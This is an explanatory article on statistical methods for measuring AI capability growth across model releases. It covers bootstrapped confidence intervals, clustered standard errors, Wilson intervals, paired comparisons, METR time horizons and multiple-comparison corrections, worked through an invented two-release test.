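# Tracking AI capability across successive model releases with bootstrapped confidence intervals and generalised linear mixed models

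## What is measured when AI models are compared release by release?

Tracking AI capability across releases means testing successive versions of AI models and estimating how much more able each one is than the last, and how fast ability is growing. A release is a version of an AI model that its developer made available on a known date, such as OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) or o3 (April 2025). Test scores are noisy, so these estimates need error bars, and two statistical tools can supply them. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data with replacement many times and recomputing the result each time. The generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) is a regression for outcomes such as success or failure, and it can separate the difficulty of the test questions from the ability of the AI. Below, "model" alone means an AI model, and "statistical model" means a set of equations that an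 analyst fits to data.

Developers and evaluators use such trends to judge whether AI progress is speeding up, and some safety commitments now depend on the answer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, examined how fast the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. (A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples.) Variations in method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at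 twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The interval alone can't settle that, because it includes values below and above two.

### One row for each run

The raw data behind such an estimate are simple. An item is one test question or task (METR calls its items tasks), and a run is one attempt by one release at one item. Each run gets a row, which records the release, its date, the item, the item's family and whether the attempt succeeded. An item family is a group of similar items on which results tend to rise and fall together, such as several questions about the same passage of text. Here are a few rows from an invented test of two releases, A and B:

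| Release | Release date | Item | Item family | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 1 | algebra | 1 |
| B | 1 July | 1 | algebra | 1 |
| A | 1 March | 2 | algebra | 1 |
| B | 1 July | 2 | algebra | 0 |
| A | 1 March | 3 | file repair | 0 |
| B | 1 July | 3 | file repair | 1 |
| A | 1 March | 4 | file repair | 0 |
| B | 1 July | 4 | file repair | 0 |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, arranges the same information as a grid, with a row for each system and a column for each item. In practice, such grids often have empty cells. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding new problems, has results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled because the older models were tested on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. The gaps therefore follow a pattern, as the models with complete results are newer and tend to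 be more capable. A table with one row per run can accommodate these gaps fairly easily, because missing attempts are simply left out and repeated attempts are added as extra rows.

Suppose the full test has 200 items and each release tries every item once. The results are:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 90 | 14 | 104 |
| A fails | 26 | 70 | 96 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

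A scores 52% and B scores 58%. Most announcements of a new release would report only those two percentages, which leaves out much of the information in the results. With these totals, the two releases' results could differ on as few as 12 items or as many as 180. They differed on 40, which we can only learn from the item-by-item results.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this complaint in *Position*. Average scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, have kept rising, but without results for individual items, they argue, nobody can tell how much of the rise is real ability and how much is contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data. Saturation also makes the average harder to interpret. On a saturated test, the best releases succeed at nearly every item, so the test no longer separates them.

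### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

B's 58% could estimate either how often B would succeed on these 200 items over repeated attempts or how often it would succeed on similar items in general, including those not in the test.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a February report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the expected success rate on a benchmark's fixed items, and generalised accuracy is the expected success rate on all items of the kind from which those items came. If pᵢ is B's chance of success on item i, B's benchmark accuracy is (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀₀)/200, and its generalised accuracy is the average of p over the whole population of possible items.

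The observed 58% is a sensible estimate of both. What differs is how wrong it is likely to be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on each item into two parts: the release's average score on that item, and a random part that changes from run to run. Only the random part can mislead someone who cares about these 200 items. Someone who cares about items in general also has to worry that the 200 were an unusually easy or hard batch. If n is the number of items and K the number of runs on each, the variance of the overall score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is

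(variance between items + average variance between runs / K) / n.

For benchmark accuracy the first term drops out. Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance between runs is 1/6. Putting 200 items into the formula gives these standard errors, a standard error being the typical size of the gap between an estimate and the truth:

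| Runs per item | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| No limit | 0 | 2.0 points |

Evaluators can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like by rerunning the test enough times. Reruns can't do the same for generalised accuracy, because they add no information about items outside the test. Two releases can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalised accuracy stays weak. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, notes this pattern among the models it tested.

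A claim that ability is growing usually concerns generalised accuracy. People who say that release B is better at programming than release A mean programming in general, not performance on 200 particular exercises. Benchmark accuracy is the right target in narrower cases, such as when a firm will use a release only on a fixed list of forms.

Benchmark authors write items that they can score automatically and discard the ones that turn out to be broken, so their items are not a random sample from Miller's "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Generalised accuracy therefore covers items that the same authors might have produced by the same methods. Error bars on the score do not show whether it also extends to ordinary work.

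### Log-odds and the logistic curve

Percentages are an awkward scale for growth because gains of the same size can remove very different shares of a model's failures. Rising from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them, while rising from 94% to 99% removes five sixths. Statisticians usually work instead with log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, and they have no upper or lower limit. A has log-odds of ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08, and B has log-odds of ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32.

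The logistic curve converts log-odds x back into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. In the simplest statistical models of test results, x is the ability of the release minus the difficulty of the item. Raising ability from 1 to 2 then has these effects:

| Item difficulty | Success at ability 1 | Success at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98% | 99% |
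| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |

The same gain in ability raises the score by 23 points on one item and by about one point on another. On a test made up of items like the one in the first row, real progress would barely change the score, a problem known as saturation. This problem is current. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

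Two published measures of ability appear often below. METR's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which a release is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. It is estimated from a logistic curve that uses human completion time as a proxy for difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find the measure attractive because it expresses ability in units people can interpret. The doubling time is how long a fitted exponential trend in the time horizon takes to double. The other measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single ability score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI puts o1 at about 143 and o3 at about 147 on this scale.

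### Fixed and random effects

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) treats the AI model as a fixed effect and the questions as random effects. In the 200-item test, releases A and B are fixed effects, meaning that each gets its own separately estimated number, because the test is meant to measure those two releases in particular. The items are random effects because each is included as a sample of its kind. The analyst treats an item's difficulty as a draw from a distribution and estimates how widely that distribution spreads. Families can have random effects too, which lets the statistical model allow for a release that does unusually well or badly on everything in one family.

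A generalised linear mixed model (GLMM) contains both fixed and random effects. Treating test items as random draws from a larger pool also connects the analysis to generalised accuracy, because the analyst can use the estimated variation in difficulty to draw inferences about items outside the test. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, is a closely related family of statistical models that estimate test takers' ability and item difficulty together.

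### Why scores differ

Several things besides growing ability can separate two releases' scores, and they call for different remedies.

The choice of items is one source of uncertainty. Release A might have scored higher on a different 200 items. This uncertainty is larger than the item count suggests when items come in families. If a test has ten questions on each of 20 passages, a release that misreads one passage may get all ten wrong, so the test provides less independent evidence than 200 unrelated questions would. A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for this by resampling at each level in turn. METR (2026) resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts.

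Results also vary by chance between runs. AI models normally pick their words with some randomness, so the same release can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, warns that two tests of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The problem is worst when each item is run only once. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) shows that scores built this way have a large variance. A single answer also hides where the variance comes from, because an item that a release failed once might be beyond it or might be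 one it usually gets right.

A trend line relates scores to release dates, but releases also differ in their developer and training. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for releases that are not reasoning models, meaning models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up was specifically one at OpenAI, which then held the lead, and that Anthropic's came about a year later. If so, a trend line through the best release at each date partly reflects which developer was ahead. The trend also depends on which releases are tested, and METR says that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

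Test conditions change too. METR (2026) increased its stock of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, and moved its testing to different software. When it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, the figures shifted somewhat, though the models had not changed. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps through a task, can also affect a score. Stanford AIMS Lab treats a model and its scaffold together as the thing being tested, because some of the model's apparent ability may come from the scaffold.

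The invented example is simpler than real comparisons in this last respect, because A and B tried the same items with the same scaffold and the same scoring. The result still depends on which 200 items were drawn and on chance variation in a single run. Of the 40 items on which the two releases disagreed, B alone solved 26 and A alone solved 14. We can then ask whether B is better on these 200 items or, more broadly, on items of this kind.

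## How does resampling put error bars on one release's score?

Before comparing B with A, we need to know how far B's 58% might be from its true score. Evaluators could find out by giving B hundreds of new 200-item tests of the same kind and measuring how much its score varied, but writing that many tests would be too expensive. With the bootstrap, the analyst instead treats the 200 existing items as a small copy of all possible items and draws new tests from that copy.

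### The bootstrap, step by step

1. Draw an item at random from B's 200 results, note whether B succeeded, and put it back. Do this 200 times. Some items will come up twice or more, and about 37% won't come up at all.
2. Compute the score on this redrawn test.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, say 10,000, and keep every score.
4. Sort the scores and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

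One redrawn test might contain 121 successes (60.5%) and the next 109 (54.5%). The middle 95% of the scores run from about 51% to 65%. Extra redraws make the ends of this interval more stable but don't narrow it, because its width depends on the 200 items.

For a plain average, a formula can replace resampling. If a release scores s on n independent items, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which for B is 3.5 points. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. B's interval is therefore 58% plus or minus 6.8 points, which matches the bootstrap. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for tests with many questions, unless the sampling scheme or the quantity being estimated is complicated. He is right about B's score, as long as the 200 items are independent.

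### Items that come in families

Suppose instead that the test has 40 families of five items each, and that B's results on any two items from the same family have a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation were zero, knowing one result wouldn't help predict the other, and if it were one, B would always get all five items in a family right or all five wrong.

If each result has variance σ², the sum of five independent results has variance 5σ². Correlation adds 0.3σ² for each of the 20 ordered pairs of items in the family, which brings the variance to 5σ² × (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 2.2 times as much. For families of m items with correlation ρ, the multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. The half-width of B's interval grows by the square root of 2.2, from 6.8 points to 10.1, so the interval runs from 48% to 68%. B's 200 items carry about as much information as 91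 independent ones.

To get this wider interval from the bootstrap, the analyst redraws whole families. Each redrawn test consists of 40 families picked with replacement, and each family brings all five of its items along. The formula-based equivalent is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends whenever questions come in groups:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

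Here sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same family. If B tends to score above its average on both items in a pair, or below it on both, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

How strong the correlation is varies a great deal between benchmarks. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered one was 3.05 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, and working backwards through the design effect gives a correlation of about 0.28. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, where many items are variants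 of one school maths template, and about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 code repositories. On B's test, those correlations would have these effects:

| Correlation within families | Variance multiplied by | Half-width of B's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.8 points |
| 0.04 | 1.16 | 7.4 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 10.1 points |
| 0.74 | 3.96 | 13.6 points |
| 1 | 5 | 15.3 points |

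The effect in the second row is small only because each family has few items. With 50 items per family, a correlation of 0.04 would nearly triple the variance.

Many published error bars are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported size. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes several paraphrases of each question in its own test, so its analysis resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

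### Where the percentile interval fails

Redrawing families works only if there are enough of them. Qiu checked this on real results by drawing many small tests from a large pool of items and counting how often the 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool. The 100-problem tests from GSM-Symbolic had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Intervals that ignored the templates hardly changed in width, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Intervals from redrawing whole families did better, but deteriorated as the families ran out:

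| Test | Families in the test | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 100 problems | 50 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic, 100 problems | 20 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic, 100 problems | 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks | 8 | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks | 4 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks | 2 | 53% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks | 1 | 0% |

The last row is expected, because with a single repository every redraw returns the same 40 tasks and the interval has no width. A test with so few families contains almost no evidence about how much families differ, and resampling can't add any. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results on similar items and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for average success on one attempt, but for the chance of at least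 one success in 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates was still only 76%.

Scores near 0% or 100% cause a different failure. If a release solves all 20 items on a short test, every redrawn test also has a score of 100%, and the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The normal formula gives the same absurd answer, because s(1 − s) is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both methods collapsing in this way on a real set of 15 competition maths problems. They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that collects all the true accuracies under which the observed score would be unsurprising. The three methods compare as follows:

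| Result | Normal formula | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 of 200 | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |
| 198 of 200 | 97.6% to 100.4% | 97.5% to 100% | 96.4% to 99.7% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The choice of method makes no practical difference for B's actual score. But for a successor that solved 198 items and failed two, the normal interval extends past 100%, and the bootstrap interval includes 100% even though the two failures rule it out.

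Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Its coverage was lower on smaller tests, and the bootstrap, with 10,000 redraws per test, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals came close to 95%, as did Bayesian intervals, for which the analyst starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and then updates on the results.

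The paper advises against normal approximations below a few hundred items, though it deliberately sets no exact cut-off. A drop from 95% to 92.5% is fairly mild, and the simulations include many true accuracies near 0 and 1, where the normal formula does worst. The case for switching to the Wilson interval is strongest for short tests and for very high or low scores. Switching also takes almost no effort, since common statistical software already includes the interval.

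The small-sample problem is harder when questions come in families. In the simulations with grouped questions, even intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors missed the true value too often on small tests. Only a Bayesian method that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every test size. But Bowyer and colleagues generated their data from the same statistical model that this method assumes, which gives it an advantage it might not have on a real benchmark.

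### The level redrawn decides what the interval means

An analyst can also redraw runs, as well as items or families. The choice of what to redraw determines which of the two accuracies the interval describes.

| Redraw | Hold fixed | The interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within each item | Families and items | Benchmark accuracy |
| Items | Nothing, if items are independent | Generalised accuracy |
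| Families, with their items | Nothing | Generalised accuracy, including families outside the test |

B's results can't support the first kind of interval, because B has only one run per item. Resampling from a single run always returns that run, so the interval would have zero width even if B's behaviour were highly erratic. The method works with several runs per item, but it underestimates the variance. With K runs, the estimate is too low on average by 1/K of the true variance, which is half with two runs and a sixth with six.

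Redrawing items already captures the variation between runs, because each item's result includes whatever luck B had on it, so runs don't need a separate redraw. Likewise, redrawing whole families already captures the variation among their items. A hierarchical bootstrap that redraws families, then items within each chosen family, therefore counts some of the variation among items twice. For B's 40 families with a correlation of 0.3, the second step raises the variance multiplier from 2.2 to about 2.8 and the half-width from 10.1 to 11.4 points. An interval that is too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow, but the extra width here comes from the double counting and isn't evidence about B.

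### Nested and crossed data

Families, items and runs are nested, since each run belongs to one item and each item to one family. An analyst can start by resampling families, keeping the items and runs that belong to each family drawn. Releases and items are crossed, since every release is tested on every item, so each result shares its release with some results and its item with others.

Redrawing single results from such a grid breaks both connections. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, works out how much this matters, using a statistical model in which each result is an overall mean plus a row effect, a column effect and a leftover. For N results in a large table with many gaps, the variances of the overall average are approximately:

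- true: (ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_E²)/N
- from redrawing single results: (σ_A² + σ_B² + σ_E²)/N
- from the pigeonhole bootstrap: ((ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_E²)/N

The three σ² terms are the variances of the row effects, column effects and residuals. ν_A is the average number of results that share a row with a given result, including that result, and ν_B is the same for columns. In Netflix's table of 100 million film ratings, ν is about 56,200 for films and 646 for customers, so resampling individual ratings would understate the films' contribution to the variance by a factor of more than 50,000.

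The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples rows and columns separately and keeps the results where the sampled rows and columns meet. In AI testing, the rows would be releases and the columns would be test items. The method gets the row and column contributions to the variance nearly right, but it counts the remaining variance about three times.

Changing the resampling scheme cannot fix this entirely. McCullagh proved in 2000 that, for a complete grid built from these three parts, no method in a very broad class of resampling schemes gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the overall average. Owen notes that subtracting twice the variance obtained by redrawing single results would cancel the pigeonhole bootstrap's excess, but could give a negative estimate. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) shows that the overstatement with two crossed factors is at most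 about threefold, and usually much less. With a third crossed factor, such as the scaffold, the bootstrap can count the variance specific to each three-way combination about seven times. The problem is somewhat less of a concern for large grids, because *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap becomes valid for averages and other smooth statistics as the numbers of rows and columns grow.

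An evaluator can often avoid the problem. If the question is about releases A and B in particular, the releases are fixed effects, so the evaluator redraws only the items and keeps both releases' results for each item drawn. Crossing is unavoidable when the claim is about releases in general, as a claim about a trend can be.

### METR's time horizons

The bootstrap is worth the effort for METR's time horizon because the time horizon is not an average and has no simple standard error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR still uses most of the paper's method.

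The first ingredient is a human time for each task. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or uses an estimate where no usable time exists. Each run by an AI model counts as a success or a failure, and tasks with graded scores get a pass mark based on human performance. METR then fits this curve to the results of each release:

log-odds of success = β(log h − log t)

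Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR estimates h and β for each release. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. An AI with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours for a task that takes a human two hours. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-horizon model in their 2025 study, at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%, which implies a β of about 1. At that slope the odds of success are simply h/t. A release with a 60-minute horizon would then have these chances:

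| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

For other slopes, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a steeper curve brings the two horizons closer together.

In a March 2026 note on its method, METR describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. Releases typically made eight runs at each task, rather than the current six. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, to keep large families from dominating. A lone task has weight 1, while each task in a family of 16 has weight 1/4, giving the family a total weight of 4. Large families still count for more than small ones, but far less than they would without the weighting. METR then picks the h and β that make the weighted record of successes and failures most probable.

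The interval comes from repeating all of this on redrawn data:

1. Draw as many families as the suite contains, with replacement.
2. Within each chosen family, redraw its tasks.
3. Within each chosen task, redraw its runs.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record h.
5. Repeat, then take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded horizons.

Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions. Because each repetition redraws the task families, the interval applies to tasks of this kind in general, as an interval for generalised accuracy does. Eighty families is well above the numbers at which Qiu found serious undercoverage, although far fewer may affect the estimate for a release whose horizon lies among the longest tasks. The extra redraws of tasks and runs counter undercoverage, because they tend to make intervals too wide.

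The intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. In one check, METR dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, and the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model's high scores on a handful of machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference. METR saw no sign that the model had memorised these tasks, and attributed the drop to noise from the small number of tasks.

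Resampling can't reveal a mistake that is made in every refit. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent releases by up to 20%. The bootstrap had applied the same penalty in all 10,000 refits, so its intervals did not reflect the error.

METR also runs the bootstrap separately for each release, which works for a single horizon but makes it hard to compare two. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are highly correlated between models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Two wide intervals can therefore overlap heavily even when one release is clearly ahead. A fair comparison has to use the same redrawn tasks for both releases.

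## Is the new release better than the last one?

Release B scored 6 points higher than release A on the invented test, 58% to 52%. To judge whether B is better, an analyst needs to know the uncertainty of that gap, which the two separate error bars don't show. Both releases were tested on the same 200 items, so comparing them item by item gives a much narrower interval for the gap than treating the two scores as independent.

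### Comparing item by item

If A and B had taken different tests, their errors would be unrelated and their variances would add:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 5.0 points

If A and B were tested on different items, the 95% interval for the difference would be 6 ± 9.7 points, or −3.7 to 15.7. The interval has to be this wide because B's items might have been easier than A's. When both releases are tested on the same items, an easy batch raises both scores, and most of that effect cancels when we subtract one from the other.

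The subtraction gives each item a difference of +1 if only B solved it, −1 if only A did, and 0 if they had the same result. Of the 200 items, 26 have a difference of +1, 14 have −1 and 160 have 0. The average difference is 12/200, or 6 points, as before. The variance is the average of the squared differences minus the square of the average difference, or 40/200 − 0.06² = 0.1964. The standard error is √(0.1964/200), or 3.1 points, so the half-width falls to 6.1 points and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 12.1.

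The gain in precision comes from the covariance of the two scores:

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

For right-or-wrong results, the covariance is the share of items that both releases solved, minus the share we would expect if their results were unrelated. Here that is 0.45 − 0.52 × 0.58 = 0.1484. The variance is therefore 0.2496 + 0.2436 − 2 × 0.1484 = 0.1964, as before. Leaving out the covariance term would make the variance 2.5 times as large, and two separate tests would need about 500 items each to match the paired result.

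Miller points out that only the items' difficulty can create this covariance, because A's luck on a run has nothing to do with B's. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that the two releases find the same items hard. He recommends publishing the correlation between the scores along with the gap and its standard error. In our example the correlation is 0.60, but the same two percentages are compatible with very different values:

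| Items with different results | Solved by B alone | Solved by A alone | Correlation | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| 40 | 26 | 14 | 0.60 | −0.1 to 12.1 |
| 180 | 96 | 84 | −0.82 | −7.1 to 19.1 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that when two models have similar accuracy, the paired standard error of the gap is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. This rule implies a correlation of about 0.5 and an interval about 30% narrower than the unpaired one. For A and B, it predicts 3.5 points, and the actual figure is 3.1. Readers who have only the published percentages can use the rule as a rough guide, although Wang didn't adjust for items that come in families.

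Pairing doesn't always help this much. Mandujano Reyes tested six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found five significant differences in 15 model comparisons, with or without pairing. The models scored only 24% to 29%, so lucky guesses, which models don't share, may account for a good part of their correct answers. Wang also found weaker correlations on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance.

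Pairing works especially well when each release is run several times on each item, because averaging the runs removes much of the random variation that pairing leaves. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 12 points to be told apart using single runs without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining it with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

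### The paired bootstrap

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) applies the same idea to the bootstrap by scoring every model on the same redrawn items. For A and B, the analyst redraws 200 items as before, looks up both releases' results on them and records B's score minus A's. The middle 95% of these differences run from about 0 to 12 points. Drawing separate items for each release would lose the pairing and make the interval wide again.

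If the items come in families, such as questions about the same passage, the analyst resamples whole families and keeps both releases' results for each. Families often matter less for the gap between releases than for a single score, because the effect of a passage that is hard for both releases mostly cancels out. The remaining effect comes from one release doing unusually well on particular families. If the differences between releases on individual items had a correlation of 0.1 within families of five, the half-width of the confidence interval would grow from 6.1 points to 7.3.

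Some evaluators report how often each model wins across the bootstrap samples. B beats A in about 97% of them, just short of the 97.5% that corresponds to significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) uses this summary to compare scaffolds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, beat a simpler one in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's usual scaffold in 14.5% of samples with GPT-5, and neither difference was significant.

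Win shares can also show how much a ranking depends on the choice of tests. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) redrew whole tests and applied each redraw to every model. The model TGTree came first in 52% of redraws and Pause-2 in 42%. Without one test, BoolQ, Pause-2 came first in 67% and TGTree in 27%.

Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that normal and bootstrap intervals for paired differences missed the true value too often on short tests, as did those for single scores. For the differences, they recommend a Bayesian method that estimates the correlation along with the two models' accuracies. It also gives the probability that one model is better, which a bootstrap win share doesn't strictly measure.

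### Overlapping intervals

Two releases can be told apart even when their separate 95% intervals overlap, as they do here, with A's running from 45% to 59% and B's from 51% to 65%. In the first row of the table above, B solved everything A did and 12 more items. That row has these same two intervals, but the interval for the gap is well clear of zero.

Requiring that the two releases' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even without pairing. For scores like these, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 13.8 points. The gap is already significant at 9.7 points in an unpaired test, and at about 6.1 points in a paired test with a correlation of 0.6.

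Many published error bars have the opposite problem and separate too soon. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the bars that AI developers plot nearly always show one standard error each way, about half the width of a 95% interval. Here, these bars would separate at a gap of 7 points, well below the gap at which an unpaired test would find a significant difference.

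METR bootstraps each model's time horizon separately, which has led to a dispute about overlapping confidence intervals. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable. The post concludes that METR's test does not distinguish the two models. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, so differences between models are "generally significant".

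The reply is right that overlap alone can't show that the test failed, but it's less clear how much this helps with neighbouring releases. In a January 2026 note, METR says only that error bars for relative comparisons are "a bit smaller" than the separate ones, which are very wide. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, for example, has an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR could compare two models directly with a paired bootstrap. For each redraw, it would pick one set of tasks, refit both models' curves on it and record the ratio of the two horizons. An interval for the ratio that excluded 1 would show a real difference.

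### Many releases, many comparisons

Ten successive releases form 45 pairs, nine of them adjacent. If all ten releases are equally good and an analyst tests every pair at the 5% level, about two of the 45 tests will be false positives on average.

Mandujano Reyes simulated a smaller case, with four equally good models and 400 shared questions. At least one of the six comparisons gave a false alarm 19% of the time. The rate would have been 26% if the comparisons were independent, but comparisons that share a model tend to give false alarms together.

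The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. It cut the false-alarm rate in the simulation to 4%, but it makes real gains harder to detect. On a test like ours, a gap would have to reach 8.7 points to count as significant with nine comparisons, and 10.2 points with 45.

Holm's correction gives the same protection and detects at least as many differences. It starts from p-values, a p-value being the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two releases were equally good. For A and B it is 0.056. With m comparisons, the steps are:

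1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

Suppose four more releases, C to F, follow B, which makes five adjacent gaps:

| Gap | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to D | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
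| E to F | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| B to C | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No, stop here |
| D to E | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| A to B | 0.056 | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, four of the gaps would pass, and with Bonferroni only one.

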